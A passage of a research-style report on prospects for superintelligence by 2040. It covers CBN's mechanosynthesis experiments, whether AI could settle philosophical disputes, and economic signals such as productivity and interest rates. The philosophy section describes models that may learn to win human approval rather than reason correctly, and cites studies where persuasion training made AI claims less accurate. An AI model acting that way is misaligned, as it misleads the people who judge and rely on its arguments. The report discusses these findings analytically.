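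CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, found a way around that problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduces a microscope whose probe ends in a flat patch of silicon, the workpiece. Identical molecules standing on the surface below act as the tips, which image the patch and can also react with it. The company first used them to remove hydrogen atoms.

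In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same method to add carbon. Mechanosynthesis means making bonds by mechanical positioning. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to expose the building site. Then they stripped the protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, which left a reactive pair of carbon atoms at its end. With the voltage off, they brought the tool and the site together 50 trillionths of a meter at a time, taking an image after each step. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they separated the tool from the site, leaving the carbon pair behind. A fresh tool molecule then supplied the next pair.

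A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reports what happened on silicon without the hydrogen cover.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Add a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
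| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

On bare silicon, the tool often kept its carbon and tore a silicon atom out of the surface, so Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is real. Covering the surrounding silicon with hydrogen nearly eliminated this. When the researchers wanted to remove silicon, they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, and the tool then removed silicon every time. Stickiness is therefore a design problem that chemists can solve, at least for these reactions, but each reaction needed its own solution.

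The error rates are still far too high for manufacturing. At the rates in the table, all four steps needed to build two neighboring chains succeed together about 70% of the time. Even if each step succeeded 97% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without an error only about 5% of the time. Repairs would help, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom left by a mistake. Their record of 163 successes without a failure is encouraging, but it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2%, while a useful factory might need a rate below one in a billion.

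The largest carbon pattern is an X of 18 atoms. The structures lasted for days or weeks, but only at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Placing each carbon pair involves taking several images, so it takes much longer than a second. Even at one pair a second, a single tip would need about 800 billion years to place a milligram of carbon.

Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the carbon work a step toward molecular assemblers and says it was awaiting publication in July. Everyone who wrote the companion paper has worked for CBN, which has applied for patents and keeps the underlying data private. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* adds that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted the idea for more than two decades, are coauthors. The results may be right, but an independent laboratory should repeat them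 before anyone relies on the exact rates.

DNA origami has the opposite strengths. In 2006 Paul Rothemund used about 200 short DNA strands to fold a long one into flat shapes about 100 nanometers across. The copies all assemble at once, so a single drop can contain billions of them. But each short strand covers several nanometers, and the strands don't always attach. Maximilian Strauss and colleagues (2018) found that 95% of the strands were present at the center of one design but only 48% at its edges. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned digest, reports new rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and a method for designing structures thousands of nanometers wide.

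Protein designers have moved faster. Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025) used an AI-based program, BindCraft, to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs they tested worked. Snodin thinks starting with proteins or similar molecules as building material is more promising than using scanning probes. But as of 2022, nobody had used large protein structures to position molecules for assembly, which might be the first step on that route.

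### What AI could speed up

AI can already search for protein shapes that people would never find by hand, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same for tools, surfaces and moving parts. It could also run thousands of microscopes, recognize failed reactions in their images and choose the next experiment. The ATLANT 3D machine is used in a small version of this process, in which AI proposes a material, the machine makes a sample and researchers test it.

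Simulation could replace many experiments but probably not all of them. In the carbon transfer, the tool usually released its carbon to the silicon, even though Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was about 1% stronger than its new bond to the silicon. A fuller simulation of the tool's motion did reproduce the transfer. Better methods and more computing power should make such predictions more reliable, but when two outcomes differ by so little, researchers still have to check experimentally which one happens. They would also need physical tests to find out whether moving parts wear out, whether stray molecules contaminate the machine, and whether errors accumulate faster than the machine can repair them.

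Making the first machine that can copy itself may take the longest. At one carbon pair a second, a single tip would need 16 years to place a billion atoms, even without errors. Engineers would have to use many tips, design a much smaller first machine or start with self-assembled parts. Each generation of tools would also have to work before it could build the next. Once a machine could copy itself, growth could be very fast. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams. If the total mass doubled every three days, it would exceed a kilogram after 56 doublings, which would take less than six months.

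### Snodin's forecasts and a thinly traded market

Snodin's forecast covers "advanced nanotechnology", which includes atomically precise manufacturing and any other nanoscale machinery with similar powers. It must make a wide range of high-performance products at roughly $1,000 a kilogram or less, and produce its own mass in about three days. He gives a 1–2% chance that this arrives by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For the case in which such AI comes first, he multiplies three guesses:

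0.16 (transformative AI by 2040) × 0.50 (the technology is feasible) × 0.40 (it arrives by 2040, given both) ≈ 3%

His total is therefore 4–5%. He calls the numbers "very made up", and his median date, if the technology is feasible, is about 2110. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites his 4–5% rather than making a separate estimate, and adds that automated research could greatly shorten the wait.

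The 16% is out of date for anyone who accepts the AI forecasts of 2026. Scott Alexander's percentiles imply about a 64% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2040. If such AI counts as transformative, Snodin's formula gives 13%. The 40% might also be too low if the AI arrives early in the 2030s and has most of a decade to work.

The only market found on the question is much more optimistic. A March 2025 copy of *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, a play-money market, shows a 59% chance, with no condition about AI. That price deserves almost no weight, because only 27 units of play money backed it and traders may have been betting on something much easier than a factory. The market's description quotes Snodin's definition of core manufacturing, which sets no minimum for speed, cost or product size.

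### How doubt about feasibility caps the probability

A superintelligence can find a design that people have missed, but it can't build something that physics or chemistry rules out. The probability of this feat is therefore

P(feasible) × P(superintelligence in time, given feasible) × P(success, given both)

Even if the last two factors were both 100%, the probability of building it by 2040 would be no higher than P(feasible). Snodin gives a 50% chance that a complex factory of stiff molecular machines is possible in principle. If it is, he gives a 10–50% chance that it could also meet his limits on cost and speed, so the chance of both is 5–25%. For advanced nanotechnology of any kind, his range is 20–70%.

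The standard for this feat doesn't define "useful speed and cost". Under it, Snodin's figures would cap the probability at 50%, or at 25% or less if a useful cost means something close to $1,000 a kilogram. These are one researcher's guesses from 2022, and he says he based them on fairly shallow thinking. The CBN experiments are a reason to raise them a little, because they show that mechanical positioning can build strong carbon bonds in sequence. But most of the doubt is about whether molecular machines can run for long, correct their own errors or copy themselves, which the experiments don't test.

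On the capability reading, which allows twenty years after superintelligence arrives, whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible matters more than how quickly it could be developed. Snodin guesses that researchers covered perhaps 10% of the distance to it in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so finishing in twenty would require progress about 16 times as fast, which is a lot but not absurd for a superintelligence with a national program behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the technology is feasible, a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040, and an 80% chance of success within the twenty years if both are true. Her overall probability is 19%. If she became certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2040 and would succeed at anything feasible, it would rise only to 40%.

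## Whether machines could resolve philosophical disputes

A machine working on philosophy would not have to wait for slow experiments, but its results would be harder to check. Doctors can count deaths and chemists can image a bond, but philosophers have no agreed way to tell whether an answer is right.

### Four meanings of "resolve"

A machine could resolve a dispute by finding the true answer, by proving it, by bringing the experts to agree, or by showing that the question was confused. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others. A machine could guess the right answer about free will without giving anyone a reason to believe it. A proof starts from premises, and a philosopher who dislikes the conclusion can reject one of them. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as when nearly all European scholars believed that the sun went round the earth. And some questions have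 no single answer. People can argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, but the argument ends once they distinguish vibrations in the air from the experience of hearing them.

The standard for whether a machine has resolved a philosophical dispute uses agreement among specialists from the opposing sides as evidence of truth, so its reliability depends largely on how good that evidence is.

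### How divided philosophers are

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers in 2009 and 1,785 in 2020. The table gives some of the 2020 results, published in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Each percentage is the share of respondents who accepted an answer or leaned toward it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and many chose "undecided" or something else.

| Topic | Leading answer | Main rivals |
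|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and we can know about it, 80% | Idealism, 7%; skepticism, 5% |
| Morality | There are moral facts, 62% | There are none, 26% |
| Free will | We have it even if physics fixes everything we do, 59% | We have it, and physics doesn't fix everything, 19%; we don't have it, 11% |
| The mind | It is physical, 52% | It is not, 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39% | Take one box, 31% |
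| Ethical theory | Character comes first, 37% | Duties, 32%; consequences, 31% |

Philosophers have a clear favorite answer to each of the questions of whether morality is objective, whether the mind is the body and whether we act freely, so OUPblog overstates the division when it describes them as almost equally split. But they agree on these answers far less than chemists agree about atoms, and more argument hasn't obviously brought them closer. The leading view of free will had 59% support in both 2009 and 2020, although the second survey drew on a wider population.

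In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by how far philosophers as a group have converged on true answers to the big questions. He compares philosophy with mathematics, using the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900. Mathematicians have since solved many of them, while a list of philosophical problems from the same period would still be mostly open.

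Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophical arguments don't compel agreement. Someone who rejects a mathematical theorem has to find a fault in the proof, and someone who rejects a result in physics has to explain away the data, but a philosopher can usually deny a premise without giving up much. Chalmers then considers deeper causes, such as disputes that are only about words, questions that have no true answer, and the limits of human minds. He thinks several contribute but none explains everything.

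One of his explanations is that questions tend to leave philosophy once philosophers find a reliable method for them, as those of physics and psychology did, so the questions that remain are the ones without a method. For this reason, Maslen (2024), in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, may be right to stay agnostic on the comparison. A test of whether machines can resolve philosophical disputes should therefore use a list of disputes chosen in advance, so that skeptics can't dismiss every question a machine settles as a scientific one.

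### The case for a better reasoner

If philosophical disputes persist in large part because of human limits, a superintelligence should be much better at resolving them. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers have broken the big questions into ever smaller technical ones, as scientists do, which makes sense only if philosophers rely on each other's findings. Yet many philosophers doubt that anyone should base a philosophical belief on an expert's word. Each of them can check only a small part of the literature, so perhaps nobody ever combines their results. A machine could read all of the literature, list the premises of every argument, and work out which combinations of views contradict each other.

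Computers have already done a little of this. Kurt Gödel left notes for a formal proof that God exists, and logicians studied versions of it for decades. In the 2010s Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the proof to automated theorem provers, which found that the axioms in Gödel's own version contradict each other. A corrected version by the logician Dana Scott passed the same check. People have also found decisive arguments that others had overlooked. In 1963 Edmund Gettier persuaded most specialists, in a three-page paper, that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge, because a justified belief can be true by luck.

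These examples are better evidence that a machine could find errors than that it could settle disputes. Philosophers have spent more than 60 years looking for a definition of knowledge to replace the one Gettier refuted, and they haven't agreed on one. Scott's corrected proof hasn't ended the dispute over God's existence either, because atheists reject its axioms.

### Disputes that rest on values

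Some disputes may remain unresolved however good the reasoning. One example in population ethics is how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Derek Parfit pointed out in the 1980s that if a larger total of happiness is always better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Most people find that repugnant, but the alternatives have consequences that look just as bad. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible. A machine could prove more theorems of this kind, but it couldn't prove which condition to give up.

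If that choice expresses only what a person cares about, there is no true answer for a machine to find. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, some philosophers now say that philosophical questions in general have no true or false answers. This would limit the probability of the feat, just as doubts about feasibility limit the probability of atomically precise manufacturing. Suppose the judges choose ten disputes and require the machine to resolve at least six. If five of them are disagreements about values, and the two sides won't accept being told so as an answer, no machine, however intelligent, can resolve the required six.

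But philosophers can't yet tell which disputes are of this kind. People once defended slavery as part of their basic moral outlook, yet many of their reasons depended on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. A machine that traced an intuition to a mistake or a cognitive bias might help resolve a disagreement that looks permanent today.

### Wei Dai and metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, argues that we have no good account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. This problem would remain even if every philosophical question had a true answer. A company can train a model to write software by rewarding programs that pass tests. In philosophy, it can reward only arguments that people approve of, so the model may learn to win approval instead of reasoning correctly, and its judges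 couldn't tell the difference.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compares philosophy to a debate in which either side can always add another argument, and to a computer program that may keep revising its output forever. Even if the program's output has reached its final value, an observer cannot be sure that it has. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a summary of an interview with Dai, lists the question of whether AI's philosophical competence will inevitably lag "dangerously behind" its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

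People did good science long before anyone had an account of scientific method, and philosophers still argue about that account. A machine might likewise learn to reason well on problems with checkable answers and then apply that skill to questions such as free will. This hope is reasonable, so Dai's argument only weakly supports the conclusion that machines can't find philosophical truths, though it gives much stronger reason to doubt that we could recognize a machine that had found them. A commenter on Dai's *Meta questions about metaphilosophy* suspects that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, in which case there would be no skill to transfer.

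### What computers can check in mathematics

Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that for centuries mathematicians established results by consensus. Now they can often use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, tests each step against basic axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

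OpenAI's releases include results with and without such a check. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them the work of an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each problem has one main result, that leaves roughly 216 for people to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises more Lean proofs as they become available.

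Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript ruined two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. Specialists have found some of the manuscripts nearly incomprehensible. Philosophers would have to check every argument a machine gave them by reading it, which is slow, and they would also disagree about what counts as an error.

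People still have to check that a formal proof proves the intended statement. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Several independent programs confirmed that the code proves the theorem stated at the top, but experts had to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. A written paper can also differ from the formal proof it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match its Lean code, though Hansen thinks the code is a correct solution.

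Mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so stating it formally is a small part of settling it. Philosophical disputes are often mostly about what the question means. The proof checker Lean could confirm that a conclusion about free will follows from a definition of "free", but philosophers disagree over the definition.

Mathematicians can also accept a proof that nobody understands. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, says he doesn't know whether anyone understands an OpenAI proof that bears on his work, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). If Lean verifies such a proof, other mathematicians can still build on it. A philosopher who couldn't follow a machine's argument for the existence of moral facts would have no comparable reason to believe it.

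### Why winning agreement is weak evidence

Without a formal check, judges have to rely on whether the arguments convince them, and AI is already very good at convincing people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with professional persuaders on two measures, neither of which requires being right. AI beat champion debaters, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

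An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%.

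Professional philosophers can be misled too, though they should be harder to mislead than members of the public chatting about politics. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's.

Suppose a machine could persuade specialists of a true answer 90% of the time and of a false one 60% of the time. A forecaster who starts at 50% should raise her confidence in the answer only to 60% when the specialists agree with the machine. If it could persuade them of false answers only 10% of the time, she could go to 90%. The specialists can estimate these rates in fields where they know the answers, but they can't be sure the rates are the same in philosophy.

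The standard's requirement that the machine argue both sides should help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But these questions had known answers, and the debaters could quote passages that a program had verified against the story, while philosophers have no such text to quote.

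### Newcomb's problem under each meaning

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, is small enough to show how much the four meanings differ. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a reliable predictor put the million in the closed box only if it foresaw that she would leave the open one. If the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings are

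one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

At 99% accuracy, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. Taking only the closed box has the higher average whenever accuracy is above 50.05%. Defenders of taking both reply that the contents are already fixed, so the player gets $1,000 more by also taking the open box, whatever is in the closed one.

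Suppose a machine's answer to Newcomb's problem is that the player should take both boxes. If there is a fact about what rationality requires, this answer may be correct, but philosophers would have no reason to believe it just because the machine gave it.

Formal proof is easy here but doesn't settle the dispute, because Lean could verify that each argument's conclusion follows from its premises. One argument rests on the assumption that a rational choice is the one associated with the best results on average, and the other on the assumption that it is the one that causes the best results. The philosophers disagree about which assumption to make.

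To resolve the problem by agreement, the machine would have to turn a split of 39% to 31% into something like 95% to 5%. Specialists in decision theory were already less divided in 2009, when about 61% favored two boxes and 26% favored one. This may be because two-boxing is right, or because people who find it convincing are more likely to take up the subject.

Showing that the question is confused looks more promising. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "rational", both camps can agree that people who take one box usually leave richer, and that the player's choice can't change what is in the closed box. They can also agree that an engineer building a robot to play the game, which the predictor will examine later, should make it take one box.

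But the player still has to take one box or both, and the two camps would still advise her differently. A machine could reduce Newcomb's problem to that one disagreement and explain exactly what each side has to accept. To meet the standard for this feat, it would also have to convince both sides that nothing remains to be settled.

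## What growth figures and interest rates show

Economic data are easier to check than a philosophical argument. If superintelligence were close, some signs might appear in public statistics. Companies would spend heavily on computers, output per worker might start to grow faster, and investors would pay different prices for bonds and shares if they expected superintelligence.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

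Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed seven tests of whether economic growth is about to accelerate sharply, and defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year. In his main model, output comes from labor and from "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves every year. If information capital is a poor substitute for labor (an elasticity of substitution below one), it contributes less to growth as computers get cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, firms keep shifting toward information capital, and its share of income approaches 100%. Growth then keeps rising because information capital also helps to produce more of itself. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years.

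An economy on that path should show signs of it decades earlier. Nordhaus found that five of the seven tests were negative and the two positive ones put the singularity about 100 years away or more. Recent data update four of the seven. The figures on productivity, pay and labor's share come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The investment figures come from Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026).

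| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Recent American data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | No. Productivity growth drifted down slightly from 1949 to 2014 | Output per hour rose 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital's share of income heads toward 100% | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 | 47%, the highest since records began in 1947 |
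| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Five technology firms' capital spending equals 14% of private investment in 2026 (forecast), up from 3% in 2022 |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No. Growth slowed after 2000 | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

The other three tests were also negative. The fall in capital goods prices wasn't accelerating, the stock of capital wasn't growing faster than output, and consumers weren't spending a larger share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest.

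Productivity has improved since Nordhaus wrote, but it isn't accelerating. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The 0.7-point difference is about what Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add, but AI can't explain all of it because the later period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising by half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would take about 70 years to rise from 47% to 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. It would have to rise about five times as fast to reach 80% by the end of 2040. He also cautioned that economists didn't understand why the share was rising, so the trend may have little to do with computers.

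Nordhaus did not think bad measurement was hiding a boom. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and any benefit to them should appear in their measured output. He estimated that counting the time people spend on free internet services would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The tests are less useful for detecting a sudden change. They assume that information capital will replace labor about as easily in the future as it did in the past. But the elasticity of substitution could jump once AI can do whole jobs, and the tests would then stay negative until shortly before growth took off. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter says that economic evidence of this kind would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. The commenter also objects that Nordhaus uses fairly limited,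 short-term data and a very particular model of technological change.

### Investment, revenue and the delay before output

Investment has changed most since 2015. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, or 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, though none of the companies has published a forecast for that year. The totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

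These figures favor the singularitarians, whose forecasts depend on this spending continuing. They show that the companies expect large profits, but the telecommunications companies did too. The spending also makes the growth figures harder to interpret. It accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and GDP counts a new data center as output whether or not it proves useful.

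AI revenue is growing very fast from a small base. The economist Basil Halperin says in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. The AI Futures Project put AI revenue at about $20 billion a year that December, and even ten times as much would be less than 1% of American GDP. AI companies could therefore keep growing very fast for several years with little effect on national output. Halperin thinks the result could be a boom like that of the late 1990s, without 30% economic growth in the next five years.

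Productivity and wage data support the economists' doubts, at least when the question is about AI's use. They are much weaker evidence about its capability, because weak links and slow diffusion can make output lag behind capability for years. A company may also keep its best models for its own research, as Anthropic did with some of the models METR assessed in October 2026. Even if research at one company doubled in pace, the change would barely show up in national statistics.

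### Why expecting superintelligence should raise interest rates

Bond prices might avoid this delay because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce, so borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest version,

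r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1.5, growth of 2% gives a rate of 4%, and growth of 10% gives 16%.

Expecting extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings save less. A 5% yearly risk of extinction has about the same effect as five extra percentage points of impatience, and would raise the 4% rate to about 9%. Because the prospect of either a good outcome or extinction would raise rates, they are easier to interpret than share prices, which might rise if people expected a good outcome but would fall if they expected extinction.

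To support the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from several countries and growth forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. But none of these countries was expected to grow by close to 10% a year for decades, so applying the relationship to superintelligence means extrapolating far beyond the data.

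The formula also assumes that investors are certain about future growth. If they think fast growth is possible but not certain, rates rise much less, because a bond is worth most to them if they don't become rich. The table applies the same values of ρ and γ to bonds that are bought at the end of 2026 and make a single payment at maturity.

| What investors expect | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
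|---|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% growth from 2031, for certain | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| 50% chance of 10% growth from 2031 | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% growth from 2041, for certain | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| 50% chance of 10% growth from 2041 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% chance of 10% growth from 2041 | 4.0% | 4.3% |

Extinction works similarly. A 50% chance that everyone dies before a 30-year bond pays out raises its yield by only about 2.3 points.

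### What yields have done

On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concludes that investors don't confidently expect growth of 10–30% soon, though he says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

The rate is below the 4% that the formula gives without any AI boom, so other forces clearly affect it. Brookings reports an estimate that the natural real rate in advanced economies has fallen from more than 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2%, partly because aging populations save more for retirement. A fall that large could easily hide the 1.9 percentage points that a 50% chance of fast growth from 2041 would add.

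Measuring how yields respond to AI news avoids some of this difficulty. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. Around the other 13, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

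Chow and colleagues' argument predicts the opposite. In the standard model, this result would mean each release lowered investors' forecasts of consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to do either. Thirty dates is a small sample, and the results weaken over longer periods or when certain combinations of two or three dates are left out. But if the effect is real, investors are paying attention to AI, and low yields don't show that they expect little from it.

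### Mistaken investors, unprofitable bets and concentrated gains

Chow and colleagues first argued in January 2023 that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that investors are badly underestimating it. The METR report of November 2026 rests on evidence from inside Anthropic that investors hadn't seen, which makes the second explanation more plausible. But investors do pay some attention to AI. In February 2026, share prices fell after an essay spread online that described mass layoffs of office workers by 2028, although the essay may not have caused the fall.

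Better-informed investors usually correct a mistaken price by betting against it, but this bet may be unattractive. Someone who expects superintelligence can short long-term bonds and profit if yields rise. If other investors aren't convinced until superintelligence arrives, though, her profit will come when she is either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. She might do better to spend more now, but one person's spending can't move world interest rates.

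That objection is weaker if other investors change their minds earlier. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at maturity loses about 44% of its value if its yield rises from 2.75% to 4.75%. A short seller could take that profit years before any superintelligence existed. She would still have to be able to hold the position until yields rose, and they might fall first for unrelated reasons.

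The distribution of the gains is a more serious problem for the argument. If a few owners of AI companies receive most of the new income, everyone else may expect to become poorer and save more in safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca of New York University, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite. In that model, each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when AI is invented, and one-year rates rise to 10–16% before it arrives. Unequal gains can therefore push rates either way, depending on how people expect to get a share of them.

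Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. PIMCO, a bond investment firm, attributes about half of the fall in yields around model releases to a decline in the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues themselves allow for another exception, in which valuable new products give people a reason to keep saving. For example, someone who expected to be able to buy a cure for aging in 2045 might save hard to afford it.

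### What AI company valuations add

Share prices and investment plans seem to imply faster growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending planned through 2027 makes sense only if AI-sector productivity rises about 2.7-fold, which on its own would add five percentage points to American GDP by 2030. When they allow for further jumps of the same size, the gain ranges up to 58 points, and expected long-term growth is about 7% a year. Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a point. The uncertainty makes people want safe assets, so high technology share prices are compatible with ordinary bond yields in a model like this.

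Wachter and Wachter infer from stock-market valuations a chance of roughly 4% a year of another jump after 2030, or about one in three over the following decade. Such a jump would still fall far short of superintelligence. Their range for 2030 also draws on the AI industry's own forecasts, so it is not independent evidence that those forecasts are right. High valuations are weak evidence of superintelligence, since a company can be highly valued for selling a useful product to most of the world's offices. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the model releases.

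### How far to move a forecast for 2030 or 2040

This evidence is most useful against forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy by about 2030. A 50% chance of 10% growth from 2031 should add about three points to the 10-year real interest rate, and such growth should soon start to show in productivity and wages. A forecaster who gives such growth a 20% chance, and thinks today's figures are half as likely if it is coming as if it is not, should lower her estimate to about 11%.

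This evidence should change a forecast for 2040 much less. Ten-year bonds bought today mature before then, 30-year yields respond only weakly to a 50% chance, and economists disagree about the direction of the effect. If superintelligence is defined by capability, the connection is even weaker, because a machine that first appears in 2039 might not affect consumption until the mid-2040s. If today's figures are 90% as likely in a world headed for superintelligence by 2040 as in one that isn't, a forecaster who starts at 40% should end at 37.5%.

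## What past forecasts and base rates are worth

Like market prices, the record of earlier forecasts is an outside check on AI forecasts. In the past few years, singularitarians have predicted AI's abilities better than skeptics have. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without it.

### Early predictions and Kurzweil's record

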